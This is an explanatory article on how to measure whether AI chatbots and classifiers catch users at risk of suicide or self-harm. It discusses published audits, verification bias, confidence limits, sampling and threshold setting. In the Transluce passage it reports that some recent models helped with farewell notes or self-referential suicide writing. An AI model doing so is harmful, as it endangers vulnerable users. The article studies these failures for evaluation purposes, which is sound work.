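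Chance is an unlikely explanation because the pattern held in all 16 variants, although these are not 16 independent patients. In both versions, ChatGPT Health advised the patient to seek care within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. But the patient with normal results was not shown the banner that offered immediate contact with a crisis line.

The researchers then expanded the set to seven cases, including a 41-year-old who wished not to wake up and a 22-year-old frightened by a first thought of self-harm. They presented each case with and without medical findings, making 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only four vignettes, and in none of the 160 replies to the other ten.

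The patient had a method in mind in six of the 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for one of these six (17%) and, the published counts imply, for three of the other eight (38%). Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern "paradoxically inverted relative to clinical severity", but the evidence that the banner was less likely for more dangerous cases is thin. One more banner among the six would have raised the 17% to 33%. The firmer conclusion is that naming a method did not reliably bring up the banner, even though the Columbia scale treats thoughts of a method as more serious than a wish to be dead.

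The study can't show how often the banner is missing in ordinary use. It tested one version of the product over three days, using seven clinician-written scenarios. Every message was also written from a template to request one of four urgency levels and a statement of confidence, which few real users would ask for.

OpenAI objected on similar grounds. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and misrepresents real-world performance. The company also said it continuously updates the model, according to Medical Brief.

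A later study partly supports the objection about format, at least for advice on urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of replies to four emergency vignettes, which described asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six other models. They scored 17% of answers as not urgent enough when they used the original template, 50% when they rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they used the patient's words but required a single-letter answer. In the two hardest cases, the free answers scored as not urgent enough typically told the patient to be seen that day, and often added when to go straight to the emergency department.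 The scoring scale put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health or its crisis banner. The format may have affected how often the banner appeared overall, but it does not explain well why the banner disappeared in the pills case, because both versions used the same basic template and asked for the same kind of answer. An update may since have fixed the fault, but showing that would require repeating the banner test on the current product.

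### What a single message leaves out

Even a carefully written test message usually gives the system more information than a real user would. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 cases ranging from routine to emergency. For each case, a language model wrote a message containing every fact needed to judge the urgency. The median message was 564 words long.

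The 15 chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the trials reused the same 28 emergency cases. The chatbots' explanations often acknowledged that the person was deteriorating severely or could no longer keep themselves safe. But the missed cases tended to lack classic signs of an emergency, such as suicidal intent or violence, and the chatbots cited this absence to justify the lower urgency.

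The 5.5% measures how well chatbots judge a case once they have all the facts. A frightened person may type one line, leaving out that she took an overdose last year and lives alone. The study did not test whether a chatbot would ask about these facts. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study in which a language model gave accurate medical advice on its own, but accuracy dropped sharply when real people supplied the information. Some users gave incomplete information or misread the answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term. The same could happen with distressed users, who may be even less willing to volunteer the important facts.

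Single messages also leave out what the user said before. Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that she has given her dog away, and forty messages later asks for help with a letter to her sister. Together the two messages are a warning sign, but a classifier that scores each message separately may flag neither, because each is ordinary on its own. Such messages may even be in different conversations.

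OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress when it interprets a later request. A separate model also writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reports that in internal tests with difficult, simulated cases of suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

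These percentages don't show how many failures remain. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of cases, or from 60% to 90%. But if the share of safe responses rose by half, it can't have been above 67% before the change, or it would now exceed 100%. ChatGPT was therefore giving an unsuitable response in at least a third of these long conversations. OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

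Independent tests with longer conversations also show progress on obvious crises and weaker results elsewhere. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for three older models.

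Many of the remaining problems arose when a user presented the danger as a request for help with a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about herself, and some helped with farewell notes. A test made up only of direct statements of intent would miss this weakness.

Recognising distress is also only part of a suitable response. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research which found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that on DistressBench, a test by the company Scale AI, models that had correctly identified a crisis failed to refer the user to resources such as a hotline in about 35% of conversations (not 35% of chatbots, as the title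 suggests). The failures were most pronounced in conversations of several turns, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead.

Test results also depend on how researchers access the model. Many tests, including the one by Weilnhammer and colleagues, use a developer interface, which provides the model without the rest of the consumer product. Transluce compared the two and found that the consumer apps were not generally safer, except that they showed banners with crisis resources. A test through the developer interface can therefore record a missing referral where a real user would have seen one in the banner. But the ChatGPT Health results are a reason not to assume that the banner always appears.

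### Languages, age groups and cultures

High overall sensitivity can hide a high miss rate in a small group. Suppose a classifier catches 92% of at-risk users who write in standard English and 50% of those who write in another language or dialect. If the second group makes up 5% of at-risk users, overall sensitivity is still about 90%.

Measuring a classifier's sensitivity separately for the smaller group takes a lot of data. If a test includes 20 at-risk users from that group and the classifier catches 18, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. With 200 such users and 180 caught, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. In a service where 1% of conversations involve an at-risk user and 5% of those users belong to the group, researchers would need about 400,000 conversations to find 200 of them.

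In their study of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex on the urgency of the advice. The tool recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data are compatible with anything from a rate 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to one 14 points higher, so the result doesn't show that the tool treats the groups equally. The researchers also varied only the patient's stated race and sex, so the test couldn't show whether the tool understands how people from different groups describe distress.

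Nelson and colleagues used only English messages in the Verily study. They note that language models often work well in other languages, but they didn't test that. JUN is available in eight languages, but participants in its two user studies had to read and write English. Translating an English test set would be a start, but it would miss idioms and indirect expressions that exist only in the other language. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that messages written by a language model may also underrepresent differences in culture and education. The ChatGPT Health researchers plan to extend their work to children's care and to languages other than English, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

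Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI from a teenager's point of view. It found that they had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content, but judged them unsafe for the full range of mental health conditions that affect young people. In a study described in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to suitable help in about 25% of conversations. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, did worse.

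These figures come from different scenarios than the adult tests, so it's unclear whether age caused the difference. To find out, researchers would have to test the same crises in both teenage and adult language. They would also need to update the slang regularly, because a disguised word that is common among teenagers this year may not have existed when the developers collected their examples.

### What external, prospective and repeated tests establish

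External validation means testing a classifier on data from a source that its developers did not use to build it. A good result shows that the classifier has learned more than the peculiarities of one dataset. Verily's second test was an external validation, and it revealed a false-alarm rate that the first test had not. But Nelson and colleagues describe the messages in both sets as simulated, so even a good result on the second would not have shown how the filter performs with real users. Real messages from another service would be stronger evidence, mainly for services whose users write in similar ways.

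In prospective validation, researchers finalize the classifier and its threshold before testing it on new cases as they arrive. The developers can't adjust the classifier to suit the test, and the messages have the same mix of explicit statements, hints, slang and routine questions that the service receives. Swaminathan and colleagues, for example, tested their telehealth system on past messages and then on new ones. A prospective test can establish how well a classifier works in one service over one period, if someone also looks for at-risk users among the unflagged messages.

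Repeating a validation test checks whether its result still holds after the software or its users have changed. Newer models are not always better at recognising emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer chatbot in each of four model families, and the newer one recognised a larger share of emergencies in two families, the same share in one and a smaller share in one. The differences were small, and with 28 cases, a single case changes the share by 3.6 percentage points. When the researchers tried to fill gaps in their data in August 2026, less than five months after the original tests, two of the 15 chatbots were no longer available through the service they had used.

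OpenAI's point about continuous updates applies to good results as well as bad ones. An update may have fixed the banner that failed in January, and a later one may break a banner that worked. Testers can detect these changes by rerunning the same messages after every update. But developers may eventually train on those messages, as NVIDIA's developers did, so each round also needs messages that no developer has seen.

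## Counting the at-risk users whom nobody flagged

In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, staff would have to read the 97,120 unflagged ones to find the 100 at-risk users whom the classifier missed. A company that skips this review can still publish a sensitivity figure, but the figure will include only the misses found in some other way.

### How uneven checking inflates sensitivity

Verification bias arises when evaluators check flagged cases more thoroughly than unflagged ones. It is familiar in medical screening, where doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone with a normal result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented study in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy as the reference standard.

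| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with 40 of the 400 with normal scans, so most of the cancers the scan missed were not counted. If the people who had biopsies are typical of others with the same scan result, there would be about 67 cancers in the abnormal group (100 × 50/75) and 50 in the normal group (400 × 5/40). The scan would then have detected 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

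The general formula for this correction, which the statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed, is:

corrected sensitivity = (*N*₁ × *p*₁) / (*N*₁ × *p*₁ + *N*₀ × *p*₀)

Here *N*₁ and *N*₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of checked cases in each group that evaluators found to be at risk. The formula assumes that only the test result influenced who was checked. If doctors also ordered biopsies for people with normal scans who looked ill, *p*₀ would be too high for the unflagged group as a whole.

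Even when that assumption holds, the corrected figure is unstable if evaluators find few missed cases. In the same example, five cancers among the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans give a sensitivity of 57%. Two would give 77%, one 87%, and none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a test for cervical cancer. The corrected sensitivity was 100% because nobody with a negative test turned out to have the disease, and one patient who did would have lowered it to 70%.

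*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes two ways checking can be uneven. In partial verification, some cases never get the reference standard, which tends to raise measured sensitivity and lower measured specificity. In differential verification, flagged and unflagged cases get different reference standards. If the flagged cases get the better standard, sensitivity and specificity both come out too high. Differential verification is hard to avoid in a live service, where trained staff judge each flag and the people who answer routine messages see the rest.

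### Cerebral's crisis message detector

Swaminathan and colleagues tested a system belonging to Cerebral, a US telehealth company whose patients can message their care team about anything from medication to appointments. The system looks for messages that suggest suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone, domestic violence or self-injury, and therefore need a crisis specialist's attention. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" also count as crises.

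Every ten minutes, the system collects new messages and keeps only those that contain a term on its list, such as "hopelessness" or "negative thoughts". A logistic regression then scores each remaining message by converting weighted counts of its words and short phrases into a probability. Messages that score above the threshold go to a Slack channel, where crisis specialists mark whether each one was flagged appropriately. Cerebral set the threshold low because its staff considered a missed crisis far worse than a false alarm.

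In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages. The keyword filter discarded 92,676 and passed the other 9,795 to the regression model. Based on the published figures, the model flagged about 780 messages, of which 516 were real crises. The reported sensitivity is 97.5% (95% confidence interval 95.8% to 98.6%).

Crisis specialists reviewed every flagged message, but there was no comparable review of the other 101,700 or so. Cerebral's policy requires staff who come across a crisis message to pass it to the crisis team, whose specialists kept a spreadsheet of any that the detector had missed. Swaminathan and colleagues presumed that every other unflagged message was safe, and they expected this method to be reliable because of the policy. It is better than no check, since staff did read the messages, but they were reading to answer patients rather than to label messages for a study. Someone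 in patient support might take "I need help" as a question about the app. Both the software and a busy reader are also more likely to miss an indirect message than an explicit one, so they may often miss the same cases.

The Begg and Greenes correction can't fix this because it needs an unbiased sample of unflagged messages, and staff raised these messages because they looked like crises. Nearly all of them were crises, so applying their rate to the other unflagged messages would give the absurd result that nearly all of those were crises too.

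Even the number of known misses is uncertain. The error analysis covers 17 missed crises, four of which the keyword filter discarded because they used phrases that weren't on its list, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". But a table in the same article lists 28 crises among the discarded messages. The filter's reported sensitivity of 99.3% is consistent with four discarded crises, while the stated prevalence of 0.55% fits 28 slightly better. With 28, the total would be 557 crises, or 0.54% of all messages; with four, it would be 533, or 0.52%. The headline figure of 97.5% appears to leave out the discarded messages, because it equals 516 of the 529 crises that reached the regression model.

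The next table shows how much the sensitivity depends on the number of missed crises. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Crises among the unflagged messages | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 17, as in the error analysis | 97% |
| 41, if the filter discarded 28 | 93% |
| 102, or one unflagged message in 1,000 | 83% |
| 508, or one unflagged message in 200 | 50% |

If staff missed one crisis in every 1,000 unflagged messages, the detector's sensitivity would be well below the reported confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance variation in the cases Cerebral counted, but not for crises that nobody recorded. The 97% is therefore best read as the share of crises known to Cerebral that the detector flagged. That figure is still useful, because the known crises include some that staff found without the detector.

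### Why Cerebral's specificity rose from 0.12 to 0.97

Before the October test, Swaminathan and colleagues tried the detector on 481 older messages. It caught 99% of the crises, but its specificity was only 0.12, so it also flagged about 284 of the 323 harmless messages. In use, its specificity was 0.97.

The researchers attribute most of the difference to how they chose the older messages. Crises were rare, so a random sample of 596 messages that contained a listed term included only 17. To find more, they labelled 606 messages that patients had sent in the seven days before a crisis recorded by Cerebral. Of these, 365 were crises. The other 241 were labelled harmless but came from people who were about to report a crisis. One began "I want nothing. I used to want things". Such a message is harder for a classifier to recognise as harmless than a note thanking staff for arranging a meeting.

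This explanation is plausible but can't account for the whole difference. Only about 29% of the harmless messages in the labelled data came from the week before a crisis. The rest came from the random sample and had passed the same kind of keyword filter as the October messages. If the detector had left 97% of the harmless messages in the random sample unflagged, its specificity would have been at least 68%, even if it had flagged every message from the week before a crisis.

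The threshold may be part of the answer. The article gives it as 0.01 in both tests, but the median score of harmless messages in October was 0.019. At that threshold, the detector would have flagged more than half of them, for a specificity below 50%. The deployed version may have used a higher threshold, or the scores may describe a different set of messages. The researchers had also retrained the model on all 1,202 labelled messages before deploying it.

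As further evidence for their explanation, they randomly removed harmless messages from the October data until crises were as common as in the older set, and the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.82, the same as in the first test. But random removal shouldn't have that effect, because AUC depends only on how the scores of crisis and harmless messages compare, and a random subset of the harmless messages has about the same distribution of scores as the full set. The drop suggests the two calculations differed in some other way.

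The specificity in use is still better established than the sensitivity, because specialists judged every flag and could count the false alarms directly, about 270 in the month. The specificity of 0.97 seems to cover only messages that reached the regression model. Across all patient messages, the detector left about 99.7% of the harmless ones unflagged, which agrees with the daily figures of 99.4% to 99.9%.

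### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

Stamatis and colleagues, a team from Slingshot AI and academia, looked more actively for missed cases in their audit of the mental health chatbot Ash. They randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A judge model, which is a language model that grades conversations in place of a person, assessed each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Two clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge model had flagged but Ash's own classifier had not, and a third settled any disagreements.

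| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's assessments needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as at risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources offered | 3 | 0 | 3 |

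In 77 of the 80 confirmed conversations, the chatbot offered crisis resources though the classifier missed the risk. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier raised no flag, but the chatbot recognised the meaning and gave crisis resources.

The three remaining conversations concerned self-injury, not suicide. In one, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash helped the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, which the user had received a week earlier. That user later thanked Ash in a comment and said the urge had passed. These failures appear mild from the transcripts, and they show how much the failure count depends on defining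 suitable help as a helpline number.

The same few counts can produce very different failure rates.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 20,000 | 0.015% | Known failures as a share of all conversations, most of them harmless |
| 3 / 800 | 0.38% | Known failures as a share of the conversations that the judge flagged |
| 3 / 80 | 3.75% | How often the chatbot offered no crisis resources when the classifier had missed a confirmed risk |
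| 80 / 536 | 15% | The classifier's miss rate in the judge's 800, if all 456 conversations that it caught were at risk |

None of these figures is the share of all at-risk users who got no help. The one with a denominator of 800 comes closest to measuring this, but it includes at least 264 conversations that the psychologists judged not to be at risk and 456 that they didn't review. The 3.75% has a clear meaning, but it is based on only 80 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 10.6%. If the classifier misses 15% of at-risk conversations and the chatbot fails in 3.75% of those, only about 0.6% get past both safeguards.

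The 15% miss rate is a minimum for the conversations that the judge flagged, because removing any of the 456 that weren't really at risk would shrink the denominator and raise the rate. If a quarter of the 456 were false alarms, the classifier would have missed 80 of 422 at-risk conversations, or 19%.

The absence of failures in December is also weaker evidence than the same result would have been in September, because the rule for sending conversations to the psychologists had become stricter. In December, the judge had to report a risk in three of its four assessments. The psychologists therefore read only 68 conversations, down from 276 in September. About half of the 68 were at risk, compared with one in six in September. But conversations in which the judge reported a risk only once or twice no longer reached a psychologist, and these could easily include an ambiguous case like the one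 with "SH".

Stamatis and colleagues changed how they described these results. In the first version of their paper, they reported a "false negative rate" of 0 in 20,000 for suicide risk and 3 in 20,000 for self-injury, and called the three cases edge cases. They also acknowledged that the failure rate was a lower bound because the psychologists had read only a selected subset. In the abstract of the later version, they call 3 in 800 a "within-pipeline conditional rate" and report no confirmed suicide-risk cases without crisis resources. That wording is more accurate, because psychologists had read fewer than 2% of the 20,000 conversations. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, discussed the first results in a Substack column that MindSite News republished. He described the 3 in 800 as "false negatives" and found the data reassuring, but also noted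 that the judge might have missed some cases.

The cases the judge would miss depend partly on its instructions. Its prompt excluded hopelessness alone and urges to self-harm that the user was resisting with coping strategies. A passing wish not to wake up counted only if other signs accompanied it. The judge might therefore have classed the woman who can't see the point of waking up tomorrow as safe, and no psychologist would then have read her conversation. These rules are a defensible way to reduce false alarms, but they also restrict which at-risk users the audit could find.

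### What six at-risk conversations can show

The later version of the paper adds a check that doesn't depend on the judge. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from all conversations with Ash, without knowing how the judge had rated them. They found six in which the user was at risk. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five of the other 594.

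A random sample avoids verification bias because clinicians check flagged and unflagged conversations in the same way, but it contains few at-risk users. The judge flagged all six, so its sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%. Its specificity of 99.2% is much more precise because it is based on 594 conversations with users who were not at risk.

For the failures of the whole system, Stamatis and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.5%. They obtained it from the rule of three, a shortcut for samples in which an event never occurred. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure:

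(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 600 conversations and no failures, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%.

That limit applies to all conversations, including the 594 in which nobody needed help. Only about 1% of the conversations involved an at-risk user, so a chatbot that never offered crisis resources would fail in about 1% of them. Ash could therefore fail a large share of the people who need help and still stay within an upper limit of 0.5%. That limit would allow up to 100 failures in the audit's 20,000 conversations, compared with the three that the psychologists found.

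The limit for at-risk users has to be calculated with *n* = 6. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases, but the exact equation gives 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. The sample is compatible with a system that helps every at-risk user and with one that fails more than a third of them. The other parts of the audit make the second possibility less likely, since the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. But the judge had flagged all 80, so they may have been easier to recognise than the ones the judge also missed.

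The random sample also casts doubt on the classifier's 15% miss rate. The sample's rate of 1% implies about 200 at-risk conversations among the 20,000, or anywhere from roughly 75 to 430 allowing for chance. The 15% figure is based on a total of 536, which is above that range, so many of the 456 conversations that the classifier caught were probably not at risk by the clinicians' standard. If the true total were 200, the 80 confirmed misses would be 40% of it. This calculation is rough, since the clinicians may have applied a stricter standard to the 600 than to the 344, and the random sample may cover a different period. It is still a reason to treat 15% as the optimistic end of the range.

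The rule of three also gives the sample size needed to answer such questions. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of at-risk users, evaluators need about 60 at-risk cases (3/0.05) with no misses. If 1% of conversations involve an at-risk user, evaluators would need to review about 6,000 random conversations to find 60 cases, ten times as many as the clinicians read for Ash.

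| Miss rate to rule out | At-risk cases needed, with none missed | Random conversations at 1% prevalence | Random conversations at 0.15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 60 | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 200,000 |

The last column uses OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, which amounts to 1.2 million of about 800 million weekly users, according to MindSite News. The estimate counts users over a week, and most of their conversations are probably about something else, so a random sample of conversations would have to be even larger.

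These numbers are also minimums because they assume that evaluators find no misses. Even a good system that misses only 2% of at-risk users has just a 30% chance of catching all 60. With one miss, evaluators would need 93 at-risk cases to rule out a miss rate of 5%, and with two misses they would need 124. The cases should also come from different people. Sixty conversations with ten users provide less information than one conversation with each of sixty users, because a classifier that misses one user's way of expressing distress will probably miss it again.

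### Sampling the unflagged conversations

Reading 6,000 conversations at five minutes each would take one clinician 500 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless ones. Stratified sampling uses the time better. Evaluators divide the conversations into groups, called strata, by how likely they are to include at-risk users. They read a random sample from every group, with a larger share from the riskier ones, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

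A conversation's weight is the number of conversations it represents. If a group contains *N*ₕ conversations and clinicians read *n*ₕ of them, each has a weight of *N*ₕ/*n*ₕ. If *x*ₕ of those they read involve a user at risk, the estimated number in the whole group is *N*ₕ × *x*ₕ/*n*ₕ. Sensitivity is then:

estimated sensitivity = *A* / (*A* + *M*)

*A* is the sum of these estimates over the flagged groups, and *M* is the sum over the unflagged groups. With one flagged and one unflagged group, this is the Begg and Greenes formula. Here, though, the evaluators choose at random which cases to check, so the formula's assumption holds by design.

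In the earlier example, the classifier flags 2,880 of 100,000 conversations and misses 100 at-risk users. Suppose that 80 of the missed users are among the 4,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold, and 20 are among the other 93,120. The evaluators, who don't know this, read all the flagged conversations and 3,000 of the unflagged ones, with the following result.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Weight | At-risk users found | Estimated total at risk |
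|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,880 | 2,880 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Unflagged, score just below the threshold | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Unflagged, low score | 93,120 | 2,000 | 46.6 | 1 | 47 |

The estimated sensitivity is 900 / (900 + 80 + 47), or 88%, close to the true 90%. Without the weights, the evaluators would count 21 misses and estimate sensitivity at 98%. Stratifying by score also makes the estimate more precise. The typical error in the estimated number of missed users is about 34, compared with about 56 if the evaluators had read 3,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random.

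Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where each at-risk user in the sample represents 47. If the evaluators had found none there, the estimated sensitivity would have been 92%, and with two it would have been 84%. Weighting doesn't remove this instability, which Cronin and Vickers describe. Evaluators can't avoid it by skipping the group, because they would miss the kinds of distress that the classifier doesn't recognise at all. When they find no at-risk users in a group's sample, they can use the rule of three to report an upper limit on how many the group contains. Here, if they found none in 2,000, the group could still contain up to 140, and the sensitivity could be as low as 80%.

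Cerebral's detector already sorts messages into three groups that clinicians could sample: those it flagged, those that passed the keyword filter but scored too low, and those that the filter discarded. The discarded group is by far the largest. If clinicians read 1,000 of its messages at random and found no crisis, the group could still contain up to about 280 crisis messages, enough to lower the detector's sensitivity to 64%. Finding none in 10,000 would lower that limit to about 28. The discarded messages are short, with a median length of 83 characters, which makes reading that many more practical, but some may be impossible to judge without the rest of the exchange.

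When two programs screen the same conversations, evaluators can group the conversations by both results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a paper on prostate cancer screening, extends the Begg and Greenes method in this way to three tests. The method estimates how many unchecked people have the disease from the rates among checked people with the same test results. In the Ash audit, psychologists reviewed the conversations that only the judge had flagged, but the audit figures include no such review of the 456 that both systems had flagged or the 19,200 that the judge had passed as safe.

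A modest amount of extra reading would narrow both gaps. Suppose psychologists read 100 of the 456 at random and found 60 at risk. The estimate for all 456 would then be 274, and the classifier's miss rate among the conversations that the judge flagged would be 80 out of 354, or 23%. If they also read 2,000 of the 19,200 and found nobody at risk, that group could contain at most about 29 at-risk conversations. If they did find any, those conversations would be especially informative, because the psychologists could check whether Ash had offered help when both the classifier and the judge had missed the danger.

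## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more at-risk users but also raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on what a flag triggers. A mistaken helpline banner briefly distracts the user, while a mistaken call to the police can lead to the user being hospitalized against their will. AI companies have mostly chosen less intrusive responses. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly with human support.

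### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Call the cost of a false alarm C_fp and the cost of a miss C_fn. The costs can be in any unit, such as minutes of staff time or a judgement of how bad each error would be. If a user is at risk with probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fp, because the action is a mistake whenever the user is not at risk. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_fn. Acting is therefore cheaper when

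*p* × C_fn > (1 − *p*) × C_fp

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The right-hand side is the best threshold, and it depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The ratio depends on the action. In the table below, the second row uses a ratio that staff at Cerebral, the telehealth company, chose for their own service. The other ratios are invented.

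| What the flag triggers | False alarms as bad as one miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 200 | 0.5% |
| Review by a crisis specialist | 20 | 4.8% |
| Message to a parent or friend | 2 | 33% |
| Police or ambulance that the user didn't ask for | 0.5 | 67% |

A single score can therefore have several thresholds. With these ratios, a user with a 10% chance of being at risk would see a banner and have her messages reviewed, but nobody would contact her parents.

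The formula requires the probability that the user needs that particular action, which can be much lower than the probability that she is in distress. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A classifier that correctly detects suicidal thoughts may still be poor at identifying who needs an ambulance immediately.

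The formula also assumes that the action helps people who are at risk, but some emergency interventions may not. The people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted, including some with experience of suicidal crises, said that "active rescue" by emergency services is often fraught, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. If a police visit would leave a suicidal person worse off, no threshold justifies sending police automatically.

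### How Cerebral set its threshold

Swaminathan and colleagues surveyed six people at Cerebral, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, about how many false alarms they would be willing to review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the group settled on 20. For a calibrated model, one whose predicted probabilities match how often crises occur, that gives a threshold of 0.048.

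The article reports that the threshold in use is 0.01. In a calibrated model, this would mean that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But the researchers chose the threshold by searching for the lowest total cost on labelled messages, and the model's scores were too high for the messages it later received. About 32% of its training messages were crises, compared with 5.4% of the October messages that reached it. Based on the published calibration figures for October, a score of 0.01 corresponded to a true probability of only about 0.3%, and a score of about 0.16 corresponded to a true probability of 4.8%.

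A deployed threshold near 0.16 would also help explain the detector's high specificity in October, since three-quarters of the harmless messages scored below 0.069. Whatever the actual threshold was, a threshold that suits one mix of messages can be far too high or too low for another.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging every message would have been slightly better than using the detector in the test on 481 older messages. The detector left 39 harmless messages and two crises unflagged. Flagging everything would have added 39 false alarms but avoided two misses, which are together as bad as 40 false alarms. With that weighting, there is little point in filtering when a third of messages are crises.

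October was different because crises were rare. The next table gives the total penalty for three approaches, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

| Approach in October | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every message to a crisis specialist | about 101,900 | 0 | about 101,900 |
| Use no detector | 0 | 533 | 10,660 |
| Use the detector, with 17 known misses | about 266 | 17 | about 600 |

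Even if staff overlooked one crisis in every 1,000 unflagged messages, the detector's total would rise only to about 2,600. The detector's true sensitivity is uncertain, but the case for using it does not depend on the exact figure.

At Cerebral, staff eventually read the unflagged messages too, so a miss usually meant a longer wait. If no staff read a chatbot's conversations, a missed user may get no help. A company that copied Cerebral's ratio of 20 for such a product would probably set its threshold too high.

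### The price of missing nobody

Developers who use a language model as a classifier can change its sensitivity by rewriting the prompt. The Swiss researchers tested five prompts on 200 chatbot segments. The miss rate fell from 87% with the first prompt to 1.1% with the fourth and zero with the fifth, while false alarms rose. The model answered in under a second on average, which is fast enough to check every message.

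The fifth prompt is better than the fourth only if it adds few enough false alarms. A miss rate of 1.1% is about one miss in 90 at-risk segments, so the fifth prompt probably caught just one more segment. In a service with 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of them at risk, the same improvement would catch about 11 more. If avoiding one miss is worth 20 false alarms, that would justify about 220 extra false alarms, or 0.2% of the 99,000 safe conversations. The test can't detect a rise that small, because it had only about 110 safe segments and a single extra false alarm would raise the rate by 0.9 percentage points. It therefore can't show whether the fifth prompt is better. It also can't show that the miss rate is zero, because finding no misses in 90 cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

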